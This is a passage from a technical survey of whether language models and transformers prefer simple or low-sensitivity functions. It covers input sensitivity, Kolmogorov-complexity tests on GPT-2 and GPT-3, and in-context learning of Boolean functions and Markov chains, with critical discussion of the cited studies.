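Estimating sensitivity requires a labelling model that is good at the task. When Hahn and colleagues used an LSTM to label RTE, every input had an estimated sensitivity of about 0.5, because the LSTM had not learned the task. On SST-2, the LSTM's estimates correlated with RoBERTa's only for reviews that the LSTM classified correctly.

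A strong model can also mislabel unusual text, so the researchers asked people to label the altered texts for 60 SST-2 reviews and 30 RTE pairs. Sensitivity estimates from these labels correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.85 for SST-2 and 0.91 for RTE. The human estimates for RTE were lower than RoBERTa's, but RTE was still clearly more sensitive than SST-2. People judged 11% to 18% of the altered texts to be nonsensical, so the model that proposed them is also a source of error.

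In a second test, 30 people looked for separate groups of words that they could rewrite to change the label. They found more of these groups in RTE than in SST-2, even though they could edit only the first sentence of each RTE pair. This supports the finding that the tasks differ in sensitivity, without relying on either model's proposals or labels.

### What pretraining might supply

Because RoBERTa succeeds on sensitive tasks, Hahn and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a network sensitive operations that are useful for language in general. Training on a particular task would then only have to add an insensitive decoder, which reads the answer from the network's internal vectors. For example, if one entry of a vector already holds the parity of the input, a decoder that copies this entry depends on a single number, although the network as a whole has sensitivity n.

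The comparison between RoBERTa and the LSTM does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the networks also differ in architecture and size. Training RoBERTa's architecture from scratch on the same tasks would be a fairer comparison. It would count against the proposal if simple decoders failed on the vectors of a frozen pretrained network but fine-tuning the whole network succeeded, because that would suggest that fine-tuning supplied the sensitive operations. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to measure how much pretraining contributes to working out who did what to whom.

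Decoders that worked equally well on untrained networks would also count against the proposal. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested this for two properties of geometric constraints in eight language models. For one property, pretraining raised the decoder's score by 0.17 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other, the decoder already scored 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained networks, and 0.72 to 0.74 after pretraining.

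A decoder can be perfectly accurate without detecting what it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a decoder distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the whole result. A good test of the proposal would therefore control for format and compare tasks of known sensitivity.

### Does sensitivity still predict difficulty?

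The 2021 results suggest that a task's sensitivity predicts little about how hard it is for pretrained models. A task is sensitive if plausible changes to the input alter the correct answer. Later studies report strong links between sensitivity and errors, but they mostly measure how often a model changes its answer, which a brittle model can do even when the correct answer stays the same.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, used Hahn and colleagues' method to alter inputs for GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and other language models. They defined sensitivity as the share of answers that differed from the most common one. Across combinations of model and prompt, its correlation with accuracy was −0.88, but only −0.55 when the models always chose the most probable token. Two of the prompts contained the correct answer, which kept sensitivity near zero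 in most of the reported cases and probably strengthened the correlation.

Lower sensitivity did not always come with higher accuracy. Adding background knowledge to GPT-3.5's prompts on commonsense questions reduced its sensitivity from 0.31 to 0.20, but also reduced its accuracy from 80% to 75%. The measure also does not show how sensitive the tasks themselves are. With one prompt, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-JT had a sensitivity of 0.31 on RTE and 0.28 on SST-2, although RTE is a much more sensitive task. GPT-JT got only 58% of RTE right, so it had the same problem as the LSTM that had not learned the task.

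*On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-context Learning* (2022) also found a negative correlation, but stressed that the correlation does not establish a cause. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) measured brittleness by reordering or relabelling the options in multiple-choice questions. In GPT-3.5 and several other large models, answers changed more often in subjects where accuracy was lower. *Brittlebench* (2026) separated the effects of brittleness from those of task difficulty, and found that prompt changes also affect commercial frontier models.

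Sensitivity was a poor predictor of which classes within a task were harder. *GeoHard* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) averaged sensitivity over each of the three classes in eight datasets, and in five of them the harder classes tended to be less sensitive. Three classes are very few for a correlation, but the failure has a plausible explanation. The neutral class was the hardest in every dataset, and in inference tasks a neutral pair often stays neutral when its text is changed, because most pairs of statements neither imply nor contradict each other.

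A model can also be too insensitive. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. The model still rejected, 92.1% of the time, the statement that one should not pull the lever. Contrast sets test for this kind of failure with groups of nearly identical examples that have different correct answers. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) describes the standard as solving every example in the set.

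Block sensitivity is harder to apply beyond classification, because two different texts can express the same answer. Lu and colleagues avoided this by using arithmetic questions with numerical answers, and again found that sensitivity fell as accuracy rose. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) applies the idea to a graph-search task whose output depends entirely on one token in the query. But one decisive token adds only 1 to the sensitivity, as in the first-bit function, so it does not make the task highly sensitive by itself.

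### Few terms, with simpler terms inside them

Kang and colleagues hid different sets of words or sentences in an input and computed the Fourier expansion of the model's output in terms of which ones were hidden. Across film reviews and two question-answering tasks, most of the important terms involved fewer than five words or sentences. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that about 200 terms were enough to approximate a sentiment classifier's output on reviews of 256 to 512 words.

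The important terms also tended to contain simpler important terms. In sentiment and image-captioning tasks, removing one input from an important term gave another important term more than 80% of the time on average. A learner could use these simpler terms to learn step by step, which sparse parity does not allow. But these expansions describe models that have already learned their tasks, and Kang and colleagues warn that their method can fail when no small set of terms dominates.

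## Do language models give higher probability to simple sequences?

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to test whether GPT-3 and GPT-2 favour simple sequences, measuring simplicity by program length instead of sensitivity. Both models favoured simple sequences after training. GPT-2 also favoured them before training, but in the longest strings tested the effect was tiny, and a preference for one token over another could explain it.

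### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning assumes that every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely. Averaged over these labellings, every learner has the same accuracy on unseen inputs, which is 50% when there are two labels.

Goldblum and colleagues dispute the common argument that the theorem means each kind of problem needs its own specialised learner. They reply that real problems look nothing like a uniform sample. Almost all strings are incompressible, and at most one in 512 has a program that is 10 or more bits shorter than the string itself, but real data compress well. The compression program bzip2 reduced a dataset of Amazon reviews to 393 MB, but only to 837 MB after random shuffling, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. If real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, a single learner biased towards low complexity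 can do well in many domains. As evidence, they trained image-recognition networks on tables of data, such as records of flight delays, with one feature per pixel. The networks generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure.

This reply disputes the theorem's assumption but not its proof. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already made a similar argument using the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ). They proved that some learner beats chance when problems follow this prior, but called the result "extremely weak". They also showed how a preference for simplicity can mislead. Suppose the true function returns the first bit of a 4-bit string, and the training set contains only the eight strings that start with 0. The simplest function that fits always returns 0, so it is wrong on all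 eight remaining strings.

### Number sequences in GPT-3

Goldblum and colleagues approximated Kolmogorov complexity by using short arithmetic expressions in place of general programs. Each expression combines the number 2 and the position i through addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The researchers listed all expressions up to a fixed size and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest one that produces it.

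GPT-3 was given the sequences with one token per digit and commas between the numbers, and its log-probabilities for the correct digits were added up. Every extra digit lowers the total, so each sequence was cut off at 30 digits. The average probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does under the Solomonoff prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did. The models' predictions also became more confident later in a sequence, so part of the effect comes from inferring the rule from earlier digits.

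The 30-digit limit makes this harder to interpret. Thirty digits can hold 20 numbers from the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, ... but only ten complete fourth powers (0, 1, 16, 81, ...). Faster-growing sequences therefore give the model fewer examples of the rule and harder arithmetic. Simple sequences such as the even numbers and the squares are also common in text, so GPT-3 may have memorised them. Giving each digit its own token prevents the tokenizer from splitting numbers irregularly, but it does not make the sequences less familiar.

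### Bit strings in GPT-2

Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-2 with random weights to remove the influence of training text. They let two arbitrary tokens stand for the bits and generated a million 10-bit strings, each from a newly initialised network. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest unit that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only 52 of the 1,024 possible strings have a complexity of 5 or less. The random networks produced low-complexity strings exponentially more often than high-complexity ones, and the bias was even stronger in pretrained GPT-2.

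The researchers also tested whether the random networks could complete a string by predicting each bit from the ones before it. The networks beat chance on low-complexity strings, but their average accuracy over all 1,024 strings must be exactly 50%. Their average on the remaining strings must therefore be below 50%, though only slightly, because there are many more of them. For example, a network that scored 70% on the 52 simplest strings would average 48.9% on the other 972.

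A third experiment compared 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source:

| Source of the strings | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues tested the hypothesis that GPT-2's strings are at least as complex as random ones, and rejected it for every model, with p-values near 0. But with so many samples, even a very small difference is statistically significant. The average complexity of the untrained networks' strings is only 0.4% below that of uniformly random strings, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap for trained networks is over a hundred times as large.

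### Repetition or simplicity?

The uniform average of 98.36 matches what the repeated-unit measure gives for random strings. The shortest repeating unit of a random 100-bit string is about 1.6 symbols shorter than the string, because the last symbol or two often match the first ones by chance. In strings from untrained GPT-2, this overlap was about 2 symbols. By a rough calculation, a source with no preference for patterns would produce about the same overlap if it picked each symbol independently and one token was twice as likely as the other.

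Untrained transformers can strongly favor particular tokens. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained networks with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a version of GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token was the top prediction for up to 10% of the inputs. The favored token depended on the random starting weights. The nonlinear function in the feedforward layers pushes the vectors for different inputs in a shared direction, and attention strengthens this effect by averaging. In a small LLaMA-2, whose design is closer to that of current models, the top token accounted for less than 0.1% of predictions, so the results for untrained GPT-2 may not apply to newer architectures.

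Token preference could explain an excess of constant strings in the 10-bit experiment, but an excess of alternating strings would need a different mechanism, such as copying earlier symbols. If each network favours one of the two tokens by 60% to 40%, constant strings appear about three times as often as they would from a fair coin, but 0101010101 appears about a fifth less often. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues found that untrained GPT-2 generates compressible sequences, and suggested that this could explain why language models repeat themselves. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that repetition remains common early in training and that transformers learn repetitive sequences without the usual long delay.

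Goldblum and colleagues treat repetition as one example of a broader preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. Their bit-string experiments support only a preference for repetition, because no other kind of pattern lowers their complexity measure. For example, 1111100000 and 0000000001 both have short descriptions, but their measured complexity is 10, the maximum and higher than that of most coin-toss strings. The GPT-3 experiment covers other patterns, but only in a trained model.

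### Tokens and training text

Renaming the symbols in a string hardly changes its Kolmogorov complexity, so a model that ranked strings by complexity alone would treat strings of 0 and 1 much like the same patterns written with two other tokens. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models, in 237 configurations, for random sequences of two given tokens. On average, sequences of 0 and 1 passed 74% of a standard set of randomness tests, while sequences of other pairs passed 46%. The researchers suggest that binary strings are so common in training text that models have learned what random ones look like.

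The language of the prompt also affects which answer a model favors. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to toss a coin, almost always answered "Tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish, but leaned towards "Heads" in French. A general preference for simplicity cannot explain this difference, because the task is equally simple in each language.

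Later training can reverse the preference for repetition. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models on generating short sequences of random numbers. Sequences from base models, which have only learned to predict text, most often contained three repetitions, as did truly random sequences. Models further trained to follow instructions most often produced none. People also tend to think that repetition looks less random than it is. All three studies show that wording and training can strongly affect how simple a model's output looks, but their prompts explicitly requested random output, so they do not measure the probabilities that models give to ordinary text.

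### Which kind of simplicity?

The direction of the bias can depend on how complexity is measured. *The Density of Thought* (2026) measured the complexity of sentences by the depth of their grammatical structure. Ten models, from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, gave higher probability to the more complex sentences. The ratio between the two groups rose from 1.40 for GPT-2 (2019) to 1.50 for Mistral 7B (2023). Deeper sentences also tend to be longer, which could make their later words easier to predict. But small models trained on equal numbers of simple and complex sentences showed the same bias.

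A short program can also produce a sequence that no practical learner can predict. A pseudorandom number generator, for example, has a short program, but its output looks random to anyone with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to what real learners can extract from data because it assumes unlimited computation. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the structure a learner with limited computation can find.

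Time-series models illustrate the difference. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether Chronos, a family of transformers for forecasting, favored a simple continuation over a more complex one. The models tended to favor the simple one, and the largest did so most consistently. But Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) found in *SuperARC* that Chronos barely reached 50% accuracy when predicting the last digit of binary strings that short programs can generate. Another forecasting model, Lag-Llama, reached 70%.

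Theory allows for such failures even in a predictor that is almost ideal on average. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that language models approximate prediction with the Solomonoff prior. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what happens when the approximation is slightly off. Suppose that a predictor's average loss is within η bits of the ideal one's. Averaged over all sources, weighted by the prior, its extra squared error is at most proportional to η. On a single source whose shortest program has K bits, the extra error can be of the order of

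η · 2^K.

With η = 0.01 and K = 20, this is about 10,000, a million times the average. The proof builds a predictor that matches the ideal one except after certain rare opening sequences, where it guesses. Average performance hardly changes because those openings almost never occur, but a source that always begins with one makes the predictor guess every time. The theorem shows how badly a predictor can do, but not that trained models fail in this way. Training on more examples of the rare sources should help, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) takes this idea furthest by training networks on the output of random programs. Larger models did better, and large transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks.

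### Finding the rule in recent models

Studies of models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-3 mostly test whether a model can find the rule behind a sequence, instead of measuring the probability it gives the sequence. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. On sequences generated by random programs, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 44.7% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 33.3%. On real text, audio and DNA, more than 95% of the correct programs that the researchers examined just repeated the input. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million pairs of programs and sequences, wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new sequences of the same kind but almost 0% of real data. Learning the patterns of one small programming language did not give it a general ability to compress.

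Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found similar behaviour in models up to GPT-4.5, which scored highest among the language models on binary strings. It reproduced every string correctly, but always by listing the positions of the ones. Models scored much higher on integer sequences, and the researchers attribute this to memorised formulas. However, the shortest program for a short string in an ordinary programming language may be one that prints it or lists the positions of its ones. The benchmark also compares the models with the method it uses to estimate complexity, which gets a perfect score by design.

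Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, adds that the benchmark does not exclude sequences with several reasonable continuations. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice. In his own test, a language model generates rules in plain English, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element", which gives H, H, L, B, B, C and so on. The test keeps a sequence only if no rule of similar complexity fits the visible terms but continues differently.

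Its measure of difficulty also takes computation into account. Let x be the visible terms and p a hint that lets a small reference model, Qwen3-14B, produce the next terms. The difficulty is the lowest value, over all hints found, of

−log₂ P(p | x) + log₂(number of tokens the reference model uses).

The first part is small when the hint is a natural continuation of x, and the second grows with the amount of reasoning needed. Because a language model determines the size of the first part, it is small for rules that rely on common knowledge, whereas a program in a minimal language would have to list every element.

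Of 151 sequences, 51 passed every check. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and counted an answer as correct only if the next five terms were all right. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 overall and −0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, the fitted accuracy curve drops below one third at about 190 bits. The hardest sequence is at 380 bits, but few sequences lie between those two values.

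Current models therefore still do better on sequences with simpler rules, at least when a language model is used to measure simplicity. Familiarity may explain much of this, because accuracy has a correlation of −0.68 with how improbable the visible terms are without any rule or hint.

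## Which hypotheses transformers choose from examples in the prompt

A language model can often use labelled examples in its prompt to answer correctly for a new input, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. As in ordinary training, several rules usually fit the examples. To study which one a model follows, researchers train transformers from scratch on prompts whose examples follow hidden rules they choose. These transformers tend to follow the simpler rule, mostly because of the mixture of rules in their training data.

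### A new function in every prompt

Each prompt has the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, and the model must predict f(xₖ). For every training prompt, the researchers draw a new function f at random from some class, along with new random inputs. The model predicts each label f(xᵢ) from xᵢ and the pairs before it, and training reduces the average error over all the labels. Since the function keeps changing, the model has to learn a procedure for working out f from the examples. The researchers then test whether this procedure works on functions that were not in the training data.

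*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used this set-up for Boolean functions, with each string as a single token. One class was conjunctions, which are ANDs of conditions such as "bit 2 is 1" and "bit 6 is 0". There are about 23 trillion conjunctions on 28 bits, and the model trained on only about 1.3 million prompts for this class, so it could not have memorised them.

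The table shows accuracy on the last string of the prompt. A weighted vote gives each bit a whole-number weight and returns 1 if the total is positive. The feedforward networks learned by gradient descent from the examples in a single prompt. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the labels of the most similar earlier strings.

| Function class | Strings in prompt | Transformer | LSTM | Feedforward | Nearest neighbour |
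|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, 28 bits | 70 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 81% |
| OR of three conjunctions, 28 bits | 100 | 95% | 96% | 91% | 80% |
| Majority of hidden positions, 28 bits | 100 | 92% | 91% | 84% | 68% |
| Weighted vote, 20 bits | 70 | 86% | 85% | 91% | 70% |
| Parity of 2 of 10 bits | 140 | 54% | 51% | 100% | 82% |
| Parity of 3 of 20 bits | 140 | 49% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Parity of any subset of 20 bits | 140 | 51% | 50% | 51% | 49% |

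To learn conjunctions, transformers needed about as many examples as Leslie Valiant's classic algorithm, which starts with every possible condition and removes those that a positive example violates. They still performed well when 10% of the training labels were wrong, and when test conjunctions had twice as many conditions as those in training.

Attention was not essential, since LSTMs nearly matched transformers on every class in the table. The gap between the two architectures on sparse functions in ordinary training therefore does not carry over to this setting. Hyena, which uses long convolutions instead of attention, matched transformers on everything except a task that required the nearest-neighbour rule, where it scored 86% and transformers scored 100%. DSS and RetNet fell more than 10 percentage points behind on one class of threshold functions.

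### Parities in context

Sensitivity does not explain why the parities were so much harder. By a rough calculation, a typical weighted vote on 20 bits has an average sensitivity of about 3, the same as a parity of 3 bits. Both classes use strings of the same length, but transformers reached 86% accuracy on the votes and stayed at chance on the parities even with twice as many examples.

Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for a better predictor of difficulty and found that transformers did best on classes of functions that tend to agree with one another. The average correlation between two random functions from the same class is 0.95 for conjunctions, 0.21 for majorities and about 0 for both parities and weighted votes. Two different parities are always uncorrelated, but two random weighted votes are usually correlated, and their average is about 0 because the positive and negative correlations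 cancel out.

Transformers fail on parities of 2 of 10 bits despite having enough information and expressivity. There are only 45 pairs of positions, and 140 examples are more than enough to identify the right one. The nearest-neighbour rule would score 82%, and transformers can learn that rule perfectly when the training labels follow it. On parities, though, the gradients fell almost to zero after a few training steps, and the models never found even this partial solution. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that a transformer may be unable to do Gaussian elimination because it processes its input in parallel. That could matter for parities of 20 bits, but checking 45 pairs does not require elimination.

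Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, confirmed the failure on the same 2-of-10 task with transformers of up to 24 layers and a million training steps. Mamba, a recurrent design that combines a short convolution with learned gates, solved the task with as few as two layers. A variant whose recurrence did not depend on the input also solved it, so the convolution or the gates may matter most. A transformer with an initial Mamba block in place of its position vectors learned the task almost as efficiently as Mamba. The LSTM, Hyena, DSS and RetNet all failed too, so the difficulty depends on details of the architecture and not simply on whether it uses attention.

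### Teaching sequences

Random examples are an inefficient way to specify a function. A teaching sequence is a set of examples that only one function in the class fits, and the experiments use the shortest one. For a conjunction with k conditions, k + 2 examples are enough. Suppose the strings have five bits and the rule is "bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0":

| String | Label | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
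| 10000 | 1 | bits 2, 4 and 5 can be 0 |
| 11011 | 1 | bits 2, 4 and 5 can be 1, so they do not matter |
| 00000 | 0 | bit 1 must be 1 |
| 10100 | 0 | bit 3 must be 0 |

These four examples rule out all but one of the 243 conjunctions on five bits, but about 268 million Boolean functions on five bits fit all four. The model can identify the rule only because its training has taught it to expect conjunctions.

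When the training prompts began with teaching sequences, transformers predicted perfectly from the end of the sequence onwards. This held for conjunctions, disjunctions (the same with OR), ORs and ANDs of three such formulas, and sparse parities. For a k-bit parity, the teaching sequence has k strings, each with a single 1 at one of the relevant positions. Transformers can therefore compute a sparse parity in context once its positions can be determined from the examples, but they fail to learn how to find those positions from random strings.

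The procedure also depended on the training prompts. Transformers trained on random examples of conjunctions could not benefit from a teaching sequence, and those trained only with teaching sequences did poorly without them. A transformer trained on an equal mixture of the two did nearly as well as the specialised model on each kind of prompt.

### Pretrained models and the nearest-neighbour rule

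Some models trained on ordinary text can infer Boolean functions, though they were not trained to do so. Bhattamishra and colleagues froze the weights of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and trained only new input and output layers. On conjunctions, the model did somewhat better than the nearest-neighbour rule and much better than a frozen network with random weights, but worse than fully trained transformers. It also learned to apply the nearest-neighbour rule almost perfectly. Eight to ten attention heads gave most of their attention to the label of the most similar earlier string. Since the attention weights were frozen, this ability must have come from training on text.

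Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B written prompts, with the bits as ordinary tokens and no mention of the function class. On conjunctions and majorities of up to 7 bits, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. At 15 bits, GPT-4 did slightly better than the rule. The models may reach similar accuracy by a different method, and the researchers do not claim that they use the rule. The rule itself is biased towards low-sensitivity functions, because it usually gives similar strings the same label.

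### When a larger class always fits

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on two nested classes, where anything from the smaller class also belongs to the larger one. This forced a choice between a simple rule and a complex one that fit equally well, which none of the experiments above did.

Their main example is the Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, called the chain's order. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the older two of the last three symbols make no difference. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on sequences of 300 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, half from random order-1 chains and half from random order-3 chains.

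They then compared the transformer's predictions on new sequences with counts from those sequences. On order-3 sequences, the predictions closely matched how often each symbol had followed the last three symbols. On order-1 sequences, they matched the counts based on only the last symbol, although the three-symbol counts would also converge to the right answer in a long enough sequence. A smaller transformer, trained on orders 1 and 2, also picked the right order.

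### What the larger class costs

Bayes' rule explains why the smaller class should be more probable when both fit. Take the string 000110110, and try to explain every bit after the first. In the smaller class, each bit is 1 with an unknown probability p. In the larger class, the probability is p₀ after a 0 and p₁ after a 1. The larger class includes the smaller one as the case p₀ = p₁. Assume that, before we see the string, all values of these probabilities are equally likely.

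The eight bits to be explained are four ones and four zeros. Averaged over all values of p, the simple class gives them the probability

∫ p⁴(1 − p)⁴ dp = 4! · 4! / 9! = 1/630.

In the larger class, four of the bits follow a 0 and four follow a 1, and each group has two ones and two zeros. The probability is

(2! · 2! / 5!)² = (1/30)² = 1/900.

The best setting in either class gives every bit a probability of ½, so the larger class fits no better. It scores lower because it spreads its probability over many combinations of p₀ and p₁, most of which predict this string badly. The odds favour the simple class by 1.4 to 1, rising to 3.7 to 1 with ten times as many bits in the same proportions and 11 to 1 with a hundred times as many. The odds grow roughly as the square root of the length T, so one extra unknown probability lowers the log of a class's score by about ½ log T.

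A chain of order s on V symbols has V^s · (V − 1) unknown probabilities. For a long sequence X, this gives the approximation in Deora and colleagues' paper:

log P(X | s) ≈ log-probability under the best-fitting chain of order s − ½ · V^s · (V − 1) · log T.

With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 unknown probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. At T = 300, the penalties are about 17 and 154 in natural logarithms. The formula overstates the difference at this length because each three-symbol history occurs only about 11 times on average, but the smaller class should still usually be favored by a wide margin. If the sequence comes from an order-3 chain, the larger class's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only as log T, so the larger class is favored on long sequences.

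The ideal prediction averages the predictions of the two classes, weighted by their probabilities given the sequence:

P(next symbol | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(next symbol | X, s).

A model that minimises its prediction error over the training mixture will approximate this average, so it will favour the simpler class without any separate preference for simplicity.

### Regression and a test on GPT-4

Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression. Each prompt had a hidden list of d weights, and each input's label was the weighted sum of its entries. In the simple class, the last d/2 weights were zero. With more than d/2 but fewer than d examples, both classes fit the examples perfectly but usually predict different labels for a new input. The transformer's predictions were much closer to the simple class's.

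In this case, the answer from Bayes' rule is even clearer. Suppose d is 4 and the prompt has three examples. Two weights can fit three labels exactly only if the labels satisfy a special relation. Labels generated with four random weights satisfy it with probability zero, so if the simple class fits all three labels exactly, they came from that class with probability one.

The researchers tested a pretrained model, GPT-4, by giving it labelled strings of 5 to 7 bits. The labels fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits". On a final string where the two rules gave different labels, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with the majority.

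A nearest-neighbour rule would be split roughly evenly on the ambiguous prompts, so it is unlikely to explain the result. But the first bit has a special position in the string, and copying it is probably a familiar pattern from text, so a fairer test would vary which bit the simple rule copies. The experiment used only 50 prompts per setting. It also cannot show which kind of simplicity matters, because copying one bit has both a shorter description and a lower average sensitivity than a three-bit majority.

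### Architecture or training mixture?

Training on the larger class alone can separate the two explanations, because a strong built-in preference for simple rules should still appear. Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, then tested them on order-1 sequences, and the models kept using three-symbol counts. Regression models trained only on tasks that use all d weights likewise kept using the d-weight solution on data from the simple class. The preference therefore came from having both classes in the training mixture.

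A stricter test is to reverse the mixture. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on functions made of waves with frequencies from 1 to 10. They measured which frequencies the model's predictions contained after only a few examples:

| Training functions | Preference after a few examples |
|---|---|
| All contain frequencies 1 to 10 equally | none |
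| Mixture with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10 | low frequencies |
| Mixture skewed towards high frequencies | high frequencies |

In the second mixture, every function contains frequency 1 but only a tenth contain frequency 10, so low frequencies are a sensible first guess. With enough examples, the models recovered the correct frequencies. Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers add no bias of their own.

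That conclusion does not always hold. The training mixture can explain how a transformer chooses between rules it has learned to use, but not which rules it learns. For example, transformers trained on parities of 2 of 10 bits do no better than chance after 140 examples, when an ideal Bayesian learner with the same training would be almost perfect.

Other results from Deora and colleagues also suggest that training favours simple rules. Transformers learned to use one-symbol counts even when order-1 chains made up only 10% of the training data. Three-symbol counts became harder to learn as the share of order-3 chains fell, and the models tended to use one-symbol counts instead. An ideal learner would not make this mistake on long sequences, because even a nine-to-one mixture of order-1 to order-3 chains shifts the log-odds by only 2.2, and the evidence in a long order-3 sequence easily outweighs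 that. Very narrow transformers learned only the one-symbol counts, and LSTMs needed much more capacity than transformers to choose the right order reliably.

Panwar and colleagues found a similar effect during training. They trained transformers on linear regression problems whose weights came from a fixed set of 128 to 2,048 weight vectors. The models first learned a general method that worked for any weights, then partly lost it as they specialised in the vectors from training. The general method is arguably simpler, so transformers may favour simplicity early in training even when they don't by the end.

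Transformers do not always choose the simplest class that fits. Deora and colleagues trained a transformer on chains of orders 1 and 3, then tested it on sequences from order-2 chains. It did not rely on one-symbol counts, but its predictions were almost as close to three-symbol counts as to the correct two-symbol ones, so it had not learned a general rule for choosing the lowest sufficient order.

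### Prediction as compression

The Bayesian penalty can also be measured in bits. In prequential coding, a compressor predicts each symbol from the earlier ones and uses −log₂ P bits to encode a symbol it gave probability P. The eight bits in the earlier example take log₂ 630 ≈ 9.3 bits with the simple class and log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits with the larger one. The larger class takes half a bit more because the compressor has to learn a second probability from the data.

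Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that this total is exactly the loss that next-token training minimises. A model that needs many examples to find the rule makes poor early predictions, which increase the loss. Training on many tasks therefore rewards procedures that find a good rule from few examples. Elmoznino and colleagues interpret this as jointly minimising error and complexity. The bound behind their argument measures complexity relative to the trained model, so a rule that is common in training can count as simple even if it looks complicated. This fits the preference for high frequencies in Panwar and colleagues' experiment.

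To test the role of the loss, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same architecture to predict labels already in the prompt instead of new ones. They compressed the examples into a small vector so that the model could not look the labels up. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, this model fitted needlessly wiggly curves, while the model trained on new labels fitted simpler ones. The difference disappeared with enough examples. Because the architecture was the same, the preference for simpler curves must have come from what the model was trained to predict.

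A model with low loss on its training tasks can still do poorly on unfamiliar ones. Elmoznino and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a version of Mastermind in which the model has to infer a hidden eight-digit code from the scores of random guesses. GPT-4 had a higher prediction loss than a baseline that ignored the guesses and reported how often each score had appeared. A small transformer trained on Mastermind did far better than both.

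### Needlessly complex explanations

Large models can also find an explanation that works but miss a simpler one. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave language models an incomplete description of an invented world and asked for hypotheses that explain a set of observations. The world is a tree of categories, each with its own members and properties. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the simplest set of hypotheses.

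They also score the quality of an answer by how often each hypothesis helps to explain an observation, compared with the simplest set. In one example, the simplest set has three hypotheses, including "all rodents are mammals", and each is used three times. A longer answer replaces that one with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about cats. Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, so the score is

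(10/5) / (9/3) = 0.67.

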